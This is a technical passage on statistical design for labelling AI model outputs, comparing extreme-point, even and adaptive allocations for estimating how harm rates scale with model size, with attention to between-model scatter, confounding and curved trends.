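Suppose a team can label models of any size and puts half its labels at each of two points. The determinant of the information matrix is then proportional to

$$(x_2-x_1)^2 \; p_1(1-p_1) \; p_2(1-p_2)$$

Moving the points apart increases the first factor. But if they are too far apart, nearly every label at one point is "harmless" and nearly every label at the other is "harmful", so the other two factors shrink towards zero. With the points at log-odds of $-c$ and $c$, the determinant is largest when $c \tanh(c/2) = 1$, or $c = 1.543$. The D-optimal design therefore puts half the labels where the harm rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. Atkinson and Woods use the equivalence theorem to check that no other design does better. As a rough guide, they recommend keeping the probabilities between 15% and 85%.

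The logistic curve reaches 17.6% at code 3.8 and 82.4% at code 12.7, and no model in the running example comes close to the upper point. If each step is a doubling, a model with code 12.7 would be more than 800 times as large as the largest model in the example. The team's models all have harm rates well below 50%. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that when every candidate is on the same side of 50%, one of the two best points is the candidate nearest to 50%, which here is the largest model.

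The other point can be approximated because logistic regression behaves much like Poisson regression when harm is rare. Poisson regression is a model for counts in which the logarithm of the rate is a straight line. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (Idais, 2026) gives the best pair of points for it. If the range is wide enough, their log rates differ by exactly 2, so one rate is about 7.4 times the other. If the range is narrower than that, the best points are its two ends.

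Dividing 14% by 7.4 gives 1.9%, and the exact logistic calculation gives 2.0%. The smallest model is therefore almost exactly the right one to pair with the largest, and the extreme-point design is still D-optimal. But a model half the size of the smallest would get no labels, although it would be worth adding if the trend were a straight line in percentage points. Its harm rate on the logistic curve would be 1.4%, too low for the extra distance to make up for it.

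In a family with a wider spread of harm rates, the extreme-point design would no longer be D-optimal. In a logistic example from Idais, success rates run from 95.3% to 99.75%. Counting failures instead of successes leaves the design unchanged, so the example also covers harm rates from 4.7% down to 0.25%. The best low-harm point to label has a rate of about 0.65%, roughly two-thirds of the way along the range on the logit scale.

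### Splitting labels between a 2% model and a 14% model

Now suppose that the team labels only the two end models and wants the difference between their harm rates in percentage points. The variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}$$

To minimize the variance of its estimate, the team gives each model labels in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of one label when a share $p$ of the model's outputs is harmful. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) states the formula. The two models' standard deviations are 0.140 and 0.347, so 71% of the labels go to the more harmful model.

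If the team wants the difference in log-odds, the split reverses. Ye, Wang and O'Connor (2023), in *Optimal trial design selection*, give its variance as

$$\frac{1}{n_1p_1(1-p_1)} + \frac{1}{n_2p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The best number of labels is now inversely proportional to the standard deviation, and 71% go to the less harmful model.

The reversal comes from the difference between absolute and relative error. With 350 labels on each model, the team can expect about 7 harmful outputs from the smallest and 49 from the largest. The standard error of the measured harm rate is 0.75 percentage points for the smallest model and 1.85 for the largest, so the largest contributes most of the uncertainty in percentage points. But 0.75 points is more than a third of a 2% rate, while 1.85 points is only about an eighth of a 14% rate. When harm is rare, log-odds reflect these relative differences, and the standard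 errors on that scale are 0.38 for the smallest model and 0.15 for the largest. The smallest therefore needs the extra labels.

| Labels on the 2% model | Labels on the 14% model | Standard error of the difference, percentage points | Standard error of the difference, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 499 | 1.84 | 0.52 |
| 350 | 350 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| 499 | 201 | 2.53 | 0.38 |

*A simulation study for comparing testing statistics in response-adaptive randomization* (Gu and Lee, 2010) reports the same reversal for clinical trials. If two treatments have success rates of 10% and 30%, the one with the 10% rate should get 39.6% of the patients when the aim is to estimate the difference in percentage points, and 60.4% when it is to estimate the difference in log-odds.

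An even split needs 18% more labels than the best split, on either scale. Using the split meant for the other scale takes 88% more labels than the best split. A team that hasn't decided how it will report the trend should therefore split evenly, which is also D-optimal for the logistic line.

These rules need a little care when the goal is to test whether two models differ at all. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* explains that equal groups generally don't maximize a test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) when outcomes are yes or no, despite the widespread belief that they always do. Neyman allocation may not maximize power either, according to the 2011 paper on adaptive allocation, because minimizing the variance of a difference is not quite the same as maximizing the power of the usual test.

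### When the labellers find nothing

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a team that labels 350 outputs from one model has a 70% chance of finding no harmful ones, because $0.999^{350} \approx 0.70$. If the team labels only two models and finds harm in just one, the logistic slope has no finite estimate, because a steeper slope always makes the observed labels slightly more probable. Statisticians call this separation. Labelling the middle models too protects against it, since a single harmful output from any of them makes the estimate finite.

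The team can still estimate the difference in percentage points, but the usual formula for its standard error is misleading. With no harmful outputs among 350, the formula sets the variance of the lower rate to zero, as if the model never did harm. That result is compatible with any rate up to about 0.85%, at 95% confidence. To have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful output at a rate of 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 labels, which would cost about $250 at the TikTok crowd price and about $12,400 at the price of the doctors who rated chatbot replies.

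Rare harm makes a trend harder to detect even when labellers find some harmful outputs. Suppose every harm rate in the running example were one-twentieth as large, rising from 0.1% to 0.7%. With 350 labels at each end, the difference of 0.6 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.48 points. In the original example, the difference is 12 points and the standard error is 2, a ratio of six. Matching that ratio with the lower rates would take about 15,900 labels in total.

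#### Penalized estimates

A simple way to keep the estimated slope finite is to add half a harmful output and half a harmless one to each model's counts. Gu and Lee include a test with this correction in their comparison. David Firth's 1993 penalized likelihood method gives the same answer when there are only two models. Atkinson and Woods cite it in connection with separation. The method adds a term that favors coefficients for which the determinant of the information matrix is large. The estimate stays finite because this determinant shrinks towards zero as the slope becomes very steep.

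For example, if labellers find 0 harmful outputs among 350 from the smallest model and 49 among 350 from the largest, the corrected slope is 0.79 per step. If the true rates are 0.1% and 14%, this is close to the true slope of 0.85. But if the smallest model's true rate is 0.01%, labellers will find no harmful outputs from it 97% of the time. With the same count for the largest model, the estimate is still 0.79, although the true slope is now 1.23. The half-output added to the smallest model's count largely determines the estimate and accounts for almost all of its standard error of about 0.24.

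Penalized estimates are better than infinite ones, but a penalty can't make up for the information lost when harmful outputs are missing from the labeled sample. A team can find more harmful outputs with the same number of labels by oversampling outputs that an automated judge has flagged.

### Designing without knowing the coefficients

All of these best designs depend on harm rates that the team hasn't measured yet. *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995) notes that this is circular, since nobody would need an experiment to estimate the coefficients if they were already known. The usual solution is a locally optimal design, which is the best design for one particular guess at the coefficients. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, a review, stresses that the guess has to be good.

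Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency a design loses when the team guesses the slope wrong and there are no limits on where to take measurements. If the team guesses a slope of 0.5 and the true slope is 2, its design is only 5.7% efficient and needs about 17 times as many labels as the best design. If it guesses 2 and the true slope is 0.5, the efficiency is 41.5%. The first mistake is worse because it puts the labels too far apart, where almost every answer is predictable.

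#### Pilot labels

A team can improve its guess of the coefficients by labelling in stages. It labels a small sample, estimates the coefficients, labels more outputs where labels would be most useful under the new estimates, and repeats until the estimates are precise enough or the budget runs out. The first sample can also reveal a curved trend.

Rare harm makes pilots less reliable too. With 20 labels on each of the seven models, the team has a 67% chance of finding no harmful outputs from the smallest one. If it then used a harm rate of zero for that model in the Neyman formula, it would give every remaining label to the largest model. It would do better to fit a curve to all 140 pilot labels, which will cover about 11 harmful outputs on average. Adapting the design to early results can also affect the final test. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) finds that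 aiming for Neyman allocation in clinical trials that adapt this way worsens an already high false-positive rate.

#### Bayesian and minimax designs

A Bayesian design starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible coefficients, and maximizes the average logarithm of the determinant over it. Idais compares this with designing for a single guess of 3 for both the intercept and the slope, using six priors with that same average. The locally optimal logistic design, which relies on the single guess, is more than 99.99% efficient under the three narrow priors (standard deviation of about 0.6 for each coefficient) and 93% to 94% efficient under the three wide ones (about 2.9). The best designs for the wide priors use three points instead of two, with about 46% of the labels at one end of the range and 27% at each of the other two points.

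These losses are far smaller than those in Atkinson and Woods, partly because Idais averages over many possible coefficients and limits the range of measurement. A model family also has a limited range, so a safety team that makes a sensible guess will probably lose little on average, though the loss could still be large for some of the coefficients.

To address this, the team can list the coefficients it considers possible and choose the minimax design, which has the best worst-case performance across that list. The team can measure performance by efficiency, so that coefficients that are hard to estimate under any design don't dominate the choice. Splitting labels evenly between the 2% and 14% models is a small example, since it is 85% efficient on both scales. Atkinson and Woods caution that minimax designs can be hard to compute and are often determined by coefficients at the edge of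 the list, which may be very unlikely.

Chen and Biros (2025), in *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design*, consider the case where nothing is known about the labels. If every answer is equally likely for every output, their criterion for logistic regression reduces to V-optimality, which doesn't depend on the coefficients. That assumption is reasonable for sorting images into balanced classes, but a team studying rare harm already knows that the probability of harm is far below 50%.

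### Selecting from a pool

With more covariates than scale, the team has to choose individual outputs from its pool. Some well-known methods for logistic regression are useless here because they require every label in advance. One is OSMAC, which Wang, Zhu and Ma published in 2018. In one version, an output's chance of selection is proportional to

$$|y_i - \hat{p}_i| \, \lVert x_i \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the estimated probability of harm and $x_i$ is the list of covariates. The method favors outputs whose labels are surprising, and nobody can know which those are before labelling. Case-control sampling, which draws separately from the harmful and harmless outputs, has the same problem. Both methods save computing time on data that somebody has already labelled, but they don't save labels.

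#### OSUMC

Zhang, Ning and Ruppert (2020), in *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints*, designed OSUMC for the case where labels are expensive. The team labels a small random pilot and uses it to estimate the coefficients and $\Phi$, the average information matrix per output. It then draws the main sample with probabilities proportional to

$$\sqrt{\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)} \; \lVert \hat{\Phi}^{-1}x_i \rVert$$

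The first factor is larger for outputs whose label is hard to predict, and the second is larger for outputs with unusual covariates. Neither depends on the output's own label. When fitting the regression, the team weights each label by the inverse of its selection probability to correct for the unequal sampling. These selection probabilities are A-optimal among methods of this kind.

Zhang and his coauthors tested OSUMC on simulated pools of 100,000 records with 20 covariates, using 500 pilot labels and repeating each test 500 times. OSUMC had a smaller error than uniform sampling for all four covariate distributions. In three of the four, it performed about as well as OSMAC, even though OSMAC had access to all 100,000 labels.

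The method helps much less when scale is the only covariate. If it used the true harm rates instead of pilot estimates, it would spread the 700 labels in the running example fairly evenly, giving each model between 74 and 124. It doesn't concentrate labels at the ends because it is designed to estimate the intercept as well as the slope.

#### IBOSS for logistic regression

*Information-based Optimal Subdata Selection for Big Data Logistic Regression*, by Cheng, Wang and Yang, presents a two-stage version of IBOSS. After a random pilot, the algorithm keeps only the outputs whose predicted log-odds are close to $-c^*$ or $c^*$, then runs ordinary IBOSS on them. With one covariate, $c^*$ is 1.543. With more covariates, the target probabilities move towards 50%, reaching about 33% and 67% with seven. In simulations, keeping 25% to 35% of the pool in the first stage worked well.

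The gain from logistic IBOSS depends heavily on the covariates. With pools of 500,000, 1,000 pilot labels and a heavy-tailed distribution, its mean squared error could be less than one-sixth of that under uniform sampling or OSMAC. For one of the normal distributions, it did no better than OSMAC. If harm is rare, the pool may contain hardly any outputs near the upper target. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm would have to change if all the predicted log-odds had the same sign.

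Yu, Liu and Wang use a simpler method in *Information-Based Optimal Subdata Selection for Non-linear Models*. They multiply each output's covariates by $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$ and run ordinary IBOSS on the results. In a simulation with a million records and seven covariates, this method had a mean squared error of 0.0219 with 1,000 selected labels plus 1,000 pilot labels. Uniform sampling needed 5,000 labels to reach 0.0204.

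Yu and colleagues recommend the method for cases where labels are expensive, because the main selection doesn't use them. But in this simulation they chose the pilot by case-control sampling, which requires labels for the whole pool. A safety team would have to use a random pilot instead, and if only 2% of the pool were harmful, 1,000 random labels would contain only about 20 harmful outputs. The comparison of 2,000 labels with 5,000 also comes from a pool in which about half the answers were yes, so it is weak evidence of how many labels the method would save when harm is rare.

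## Why can't more labels make up for too few models?

With enough labels, a team could measure the harm rates of its smallest and largest models almost exactly. It would then know how much those two models differ, but not how much of the difference comes from scale. Data, safety training and random choices during training vary from model to model, so two models of the same size can have different harm rates. The standard errors so far don't include this scatter because they were calculated as if every model lay exactly on the line. The team can reduce the scatter's effect on the slope by adding models, but not by labeling more outputs from the same ones.

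### A model with two levels of noise

Let $h_j$ be the true harm rate of model $j$, which the team would find by labelling unlimited outputs, and let $y_{ij}$ be the label of its output $i$. The two-level model is

$$h_j = \alpha + \beta x_j + u_j, \qquad y_{ij} = h_j + e_{ij}$$

The deviation $u_j$ is the same for every output of model $j$, and its standard deviation across models is $\tau$. The labelling noise $e_{ij}$ differs from output to output. With $n_j$ labels, the measured harm rate of model $j$ varies around the line with variance

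$$\tau^2 + \frac{h_j(1-h_j)}{n_j}$$

Labels reduce only the second term.

In the running example, both designs are symmetric around code 0 and give each model they use the same number of labels. Scatter between models then adds $\tau^2 / \sum x_j^2$ to the variance of the slope, where the sum has one term per model. For the two end models the sum is 9 + 9 = 18, and for all seven it is 28. With $\tau$ in percentage points and $N$ labels in total, the slope variances are

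$$\text{extreme-point: } \frac{\tau^2}{18} + \frac{78}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{even: } \frac{\tau^2}{28} + \frac{177}{N}$$

The terms with $N$ are the labelling variances from before, calculated from each model's own harm rate. As the number of labels grows they vanish, leaving $\tau^2/18$ and $\tau^2/28$. The two designs are equally precise when

$$\tau^2\left(\frac{1}{18}-\frac{1}{28}\right) = \frac{177-78}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \approx \frac{5{,}000}{\tau^2}$$

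If $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the even design overtakes the extreme-point design at about 1,250 labels. The table gives the slope's standard error in percentage points per step.

| τ, percentage points | Labels at which the even design overtakes | Extremes, 700 labels | Even, 700 labels | Extremes, unlimited labels | Even, unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
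| 1 | 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 560 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 0.94 |

With 700 labels, the extreme-point design is better only if $\tau$ is below about 2.7 points. When $\tau$ is 2, increasing the budget to 7,000 labels lowers the extreme-point design's standard error only from 0.58 to 0.48, while the even design's would be 0.41.

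A compromise is to label only the two smallest and two largest models. This gives a sum of 26, almost as much as all seven, and keeps the labels far from the centre. With $\tau$ at 2, the standard error is 0.56 at 700 labels. Between about 450 and 6,200 labels, this four-model design is more precise than both the two-model design and the even design.

### How much do similar models differ?

The four Gemma-3 rates scatter around their fitted line with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. This is at best a rough guide to $\tau$, because it comes from only four models and includes sampling error and any curvature in the trend.

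Repeated training runs give cleaner evidence. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety, reports that results varied between training runs about twice as much as the usual sampling error bar would suggest.

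Seeds account for only part of the variation between models. Among 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 49% of the variance in overall non-refusal rates to the training data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed used in later training.

Differences between developers can be far larger. *SafeTune* (2026) tested several models of around 1 billion parameters on the same 137 harmful prompts. Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses to 74.5% of them and Gemma3 1B to 54.0%, while Llama3.2 1B and Deepseek-R1 1.5B gave few harmful responses.

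*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 45 open-weight models on 270 harmful instructions each and regressed the violation rate on size and release date. The remaining variance between models was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Sampling error explains little of that, since its standard deviation is at most about 3 points with 270 instructions per model. The average violation rate was 69%, so there was more room for models to differ than in the running example. For seven models with that much scatter and equally noisy labels, spaced as in the example, the even design would overtake at about 70 labels, or 10 per model.

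A $\tau$ of 2 points is therefore plausible for low harm rates within one carefully controlled family, but far too small for a collection of models from different developers.

### More models at each end

The even design wins with many labels because it uses more models, not because it uses middle-sized ones. If the team has $a$ models at the small end and $b$ at the large end, and divides each end's half of the labels equally among them, the scatter contributes

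$$\frac{\tau^2}{36}\left(\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

to the slope variance. The labelling term barely changes. With one model at each end this is $\tau^2/18$. With two at each end it is $\tau^2/36$, which is smaller than the $\tau^2/28$ of the seven evenly spaced models. If $\tau$ is 2 points, four such models and 700 labels give a standard error of 0.47, compared with 0.63 for the even design. With seven models, three at one end and four at the other, the scatter term is 2.2 times smaller than with the same number evenly spaced. That is almost the full advantage of extremes that the one-level calculation promised.

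Few teams have several comparable models at the large end, where each training run is expensive. Small models are cheaper, and four of them with one large model give about the same scatter term as the seven evenly spaced models. But with only one large model, that term can't fall below $\tau^2/36$, however many small models the team adds.

The extra models must also vary independently in everything that makes models differ, including the training recipe. Rerunning the same recipe with new seeds averages out the randomness of training but not any peculiarity of the recipe. Repeated runs at one end of the range can still change the estimated trend. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models, Canale estimated how fast the training effort needed to correct sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) grows with model size. Adding two seeds at the largest size, 72 billion parameters, lowered the estimated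 exponent from 0.89 to 0.83.

### Why 700 labels are not 700 observations of scale

Suppose the team ignores $\tau$ and fits an ordinary regression to the 700 labels from its two end models. The software treats each label as independent evidence about scale and gives a standard error of 0.33, but the true standard error is 0.58 if $\tau$ is 2. An interval meant to contain the true slope 95% of the time would contain it about 74% of the time. With 7,000 labels, that rate would fall to about 33%, because the interval shrinks much faster than the actual error.

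*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to treating 40 answers from one person as answers from 40 people. Survey statisticians measure its effect with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

$$1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the number of labels per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels from the same model after accounting for scale. In the example, $\rho$ is only about 0.005. But with 350 labels on each of two models, the design effect is 2.9, so the 700 labels are equivalent to about 240 independent ones. With 100 labels on each of seven models, the design effect is 1.5, and the 700 labels are equivalent to about 460 independent ones.

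#### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction, clustered standard errors, into language model evaluation. He used them for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. They allow answers within a group to be correlated and require independence only between groups. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one.

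For a safety trend, the groups are the models. If $r_{ij}$ is the gap between a label and the fitted line, and the mean code is 0, the clustered variance of the slope is

$$\frac{\sum_j x_j^2 \left(\sum_i r_{ij}\right)^2}{S^2}$$

with $S$ the sum of squared codes over all labels, as before. The inner sum is large when a model's outputs are mostly on one side of the line, which is how scatter between models shows up in the data.

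The formula fails for two models. A line through two measured rates fits both exactly, so each inner sum is zero and so is the standard error. With a handful of models, the formula works but tends to underestimate the standard error. According to *GYROval*, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% even when they compare 11 to 20 models, and the usual minimum is about 50 groups.

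A safer method for a small family is to treat each model's measured rate as one observation and fit the line to those rates. The scatter of the seven rates around the line contains both kinds of noise, so the team doesn't need to separate them. The interval must then use the $t$ distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from few points. For seven models, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. In the example, it would typically extend about 1.6 points either side of a slope of 2. For three models the multiplier is 12.7, and for two it is undefined. Canale calculates with this method that going from five to seven model sizes over the same hundredfold range narrows the interval by more than a quarter.

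#### Random effects

The team can also estimate $\tau$ by fitting the two-level model with $u_j$ as a random effect, meaning a draw from a distribution whose variance the software estimates. This works better than separate averages when some models have many more labels than others. Nakao and Takemoto checked their results this way, using all 12,150 responses. Their regression on the 45 model-level rates had a standard error of 2.5 points for the effect of size, while treating the responses as independent would have given about half a point.

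With few groups, the estimated variance between groups can be zero even when the true variance isn't. Nakao and Takemoto estimate no variance between model families after controlling for size and date, but they have only four families and call the result suggestive. Mandujano Reyes (2026) warns in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that when the estimate is zero, the software reverts to an ordinary regression without notice.

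None of these corrections can make a trend estimated from two models reliable, because the labels can't separate the effect of scale from other differences between the models. The psychology workflow recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of those models only. If the team only wants to know whether its largest model is more harmful than its smallest, $\tau$ doesn't matter and the smaller standard error is correct.

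### Giving every model the same prompts

Besides making the comparison fair, using the same prompts for every model can make it more precise. With $n$ shared prompts, the variance of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Miller calls the reduction "free", and a team that pays per label does get it at no extra cost if it labels every chosen model's answers to the same prompts.

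Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when scores are paired by question, the variance of the difference between two models is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, or half of what unpaired samples would give. The gain was smaller when Mandujano Reyes compared six models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 exam questions. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, and pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from 1.57 to 1.30 points. This reduction required a regression term for each question, and a term for each subject area left the standard error at 1.57.

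Pairing helps less when harm is rare. In the running example, the overlap is greatest if every prompt that draws a harmful output from the 2% model also draws one from the 14% model. Even then, the variance of the difference falls by only a quarter, and the standard error of the 12-point difference goes from 2.00 to 1.74. Pairing also doesn't reduce $\tau$, so with $\tau$ at 2, the slope's standard error under the extreme-point design would fall from 0.58 to 0.55 at best.

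Wang also recommends averaging several answers to each prompt, because randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of prompts does. That advice suits tests that a computer can grade at almost no cost. When people do the labelling, a label on a new prompt reduces noise more than a label on another answer to an old prompt, because it averages out both kinds of noise.

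### When scale comes with a different family

So far, we have assumed that the deviations $u_j$ are unrelated to scale. If larger models also tend to be newer, or to have had more safety training, the slope is biased as well as noisy. Suppose the largest model in the running example came out a year after the smallest, and newer safety training cut its harm rate by 6 points. The team would measure a slope of 1 instead of 2, and more labels would make the team more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

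Release date matters about as much as size in Nakao and Takemoto's data. An increase of one standard deviation in log size lowers the violation rate by 10.5 points, and the same increase in release date lowers it by 13.0. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, likewise finds newer generations safer than older ones at similar parameter counts.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares sycophancy in Google's larger Gemini Pro models and smaller Flash models, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. In generation 2.5, Pro scored 1.94 and Flash 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. A team that compared the older Flash with the newer Pro would find the larger model 0.25 points less sycophantic. If it compared the newer Flash with the older Pro, it would find the larger model 0.41 points more sycophantic.

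Safety training can also outweigh a large difference in size. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), larger models were safer before extra safety training, but extra training on 1,000 examples made Llama-3.1-8B safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nine times its size.

Researchers often compare sizes across families anyway. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of badly written prompts on the security of code from ten models. Every model wrote more vulnerable code as the prompts got worse, and this finding is sound because it compares each model with itself. Their claim that the effect was stronger in models with more parameters is much harder to support. Four of the ten models have undisclosed sizes, and of the other six, only Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same generation of one family. The smallest,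 CodeQwen1.5-7B, specializes in code and wrote safer code than Claude-Sonnet-4, a general model. An extreme-point design that paired CodeQwen1.5-7B with one of the 32-billion-parameter models would count the effects of specialization, developer and release date as effects of scale.

Adding more models doesn't by itself remove this problem. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.27 between model size and harmful answers to programming requests, across models of 3 to 504 billion parameters. It notes that larger organizations can afford both larger models and more safety work, which would produce the same correlation. *SAGE* (2025), which also compares model families, finds significant differences between them and no apparent trend with size.

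If the team knows the confounding variable, it can add it to the regression, unless that variable is perfectly correlated with scale. With two models the correlation is always perfect, so no adjustment is possible. With seven models the team could adjust for release date, but a correlation of 0.8 between release date and scale would multiply the slope's variance by 2.8.

The usual way to handle differences between families is to give each family its own intercept. The slope then comes entirely from differences within families, so a generally cautious developer can't distort it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes regressions of this kind among its baselines for predicting benchmark scores, and the one based on training compute did slightly better than the paper's own method. Separate intercepts also make extreme-point designs attractive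 again, because a team could label the smallest and largest models from each of several families. This would give it several models at each end and a fair comparison within each pair. The team would have to assume that the slope is similar in every family, and the two Gemini generations are a reason to doubt that.

Models within a family can still differ in more than size. Canale recommends starting from models trained on the same data and applying one safety-training procedure at every size. Pythia, a public family of 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, meets the first condition because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. Qwen2.5 covers a wider range, up to 72 billion parameters, but its models also differ in architecture and pretraining settings.

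## What goes wrong when the trend is not a straight line?

The case for labelling only the smallest and largest models rests on a straight-line trend. If the true trend bends or jumps, the slope a team estimates depends on which models it labels, and a team that labels only two models can't notice the problem. Suppose the seven models in the running example had followed one of three other trends:

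| Model code | Straight line | Gentle curve | Jump | U-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 2.0% | 2% | 14% |
| −2 | 4% | 2.8% | 2% | 9% |
| −1 | 6% | 3.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 0 | 8% | 5.4% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 10.3% | 2% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 14.0% | 14% | 14% |
| Slope from the two end models, points per step | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Slope of the best line through all seven | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.29 | 0 |

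The gentle curve is the logistic curve through 2% and 14%. In the jump, the harm rate is 2% for every model except the largest, where it is 14%. In the U-shape, the harm rate is 5% plus 1 percentage point times the square of the model's code.

The straight line, the gentle curve and the jump have the same harm rates at both ends, so a team that labels only the end models can't tell them apart. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, makes the same point about studies of human judgment. He draws several curves that meet at both ends and notes that the end values, which are best for estimating a slope, are "useless for distinguishing between the alternative function forms".

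### The bias formula

To see how much a wrong shape distorts the slope, write the labels as a line plus a departure from it:

$$y = X\beta + f + \varepsilon$$

Each row of $X$ holds a 1 and the code of the model that wrote the output. The intercept and slope of the line are in $\beta$, $f$ is the gap between the true harm rate and the line, and $\varepsilon$ is the labelling noise. If the team labels a subset $S$ of the pool, the least-squares estimate is

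$$\hat{\beta}_S = (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top y_S = \beta + (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top f_S + (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top \varepsilon_S$$

Over many repetitions the noise term averages to zero, but the term with $f$ stays the same. That term is the bias:

$$\text{bias} = (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top f_S$$

When the mean code of the labelled outputs is 0, the slope's part of this is simple. With $n_j$ labels on model $j$, it is

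$$\frac{\sum_j n_j x_j f_j}{\sum_j n_j x_j^2}$$

If the team buys ten times as many labels for every model, the variance falls to a tenth, but the bias doesn't change because the top and bottom of this fraction both grow tenfold. The team can calculate the variance in advance but not the bias, because the bias depends on $f$, which is unknown until somebody labels the outputs.

The formula measures departures from a line, but a curved trend has no true line, so Kong and colleagues use the line that best fits the whole pool. They explain that this loses no generality, because any part of $f$ that is linear over the pool can move into $\beta$. An even design then has no bias if every model contributed the same number of outputs to the pool, because it labels the models in the same proportions as the pool. Random sampling has no bias on average. *Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least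 Squares Regression* (Li and Meng, 2021) states the general result that a simple random subsample gives an unbiased estimate of the line that the full data would give.

### A jump at the largest model

For the jump, the best line through all seven models has a slope of 1.29 percentage points per step (0.0129 as a proportion). The true rate is 2.14 points above this line for the smallest model and 6.43 points above it for the largest. With equal numbers of labels at the two ends, the bias of the slope is

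$$\frac{(-3)(2.14) + (3)(6.43)}{9 + 9} = 0.71$$

This is the difference between the 2.00 that the end models give and the 1.29 of the best line.

The usual way to compare a biased estimate with a noisier unbiased one is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Meng, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *LowCon*, apply this split to label selection and point out that the selection with the smallest variance need not have the smallest error. With $N$ labels in total, and measured against the best line through all seven models, the mean squared errors of the slope are

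$$\text{extreme-point: } 0.51 + \frac{78}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{even: } \frac{130}{N}$$

The two designs have equal error at about 100 labels. With fewer labels, the extreme-point design is better because its lower variance makes up for its bias. With more, the even design is better, and its advantage grows with every label. The table gives the square root of each error, in percentage points per step.

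| Labels | Extreme-point design, standard error only | Extreme-point design, bias included | Even design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 700 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 7,000 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

A team that labels only the ends can calculate only the standard error, which looks reassuringly small. With 700 labels, the team's 95% confidence interval would contain the slope of the best line about 43% of the time, and with 7,000 labels it almost never would.

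The crossover depends heavily on the shape of the trend. For the gentle curve, the slopes are 2.00 and 1.95, and the extreme-point design has the smaller mean squared error until the team has about 38,000 labels. Few teams will label that many outputs, so mild curvature is a poor reason to avoid the extremes if the team wants only a slope. An abrupt change is far more damaging. Kong and colleagues also had their largest errors with a threshold when they tested their own selection method on four kinds of departure.

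Meng and colleagues illustrate the danger with data from a straight line plus a wave. They select ten points by leverage sampling, and the fitted line is far from the line fitted to the full data. This is weak evidence about misspecification, because ten noisy points can give a bad line even when a straight line is the correct model, as Li and Meng show with a random sample of ten. The calculation for the jump is more informative because it separates bias from noise.

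### Different designs estimate different slopes

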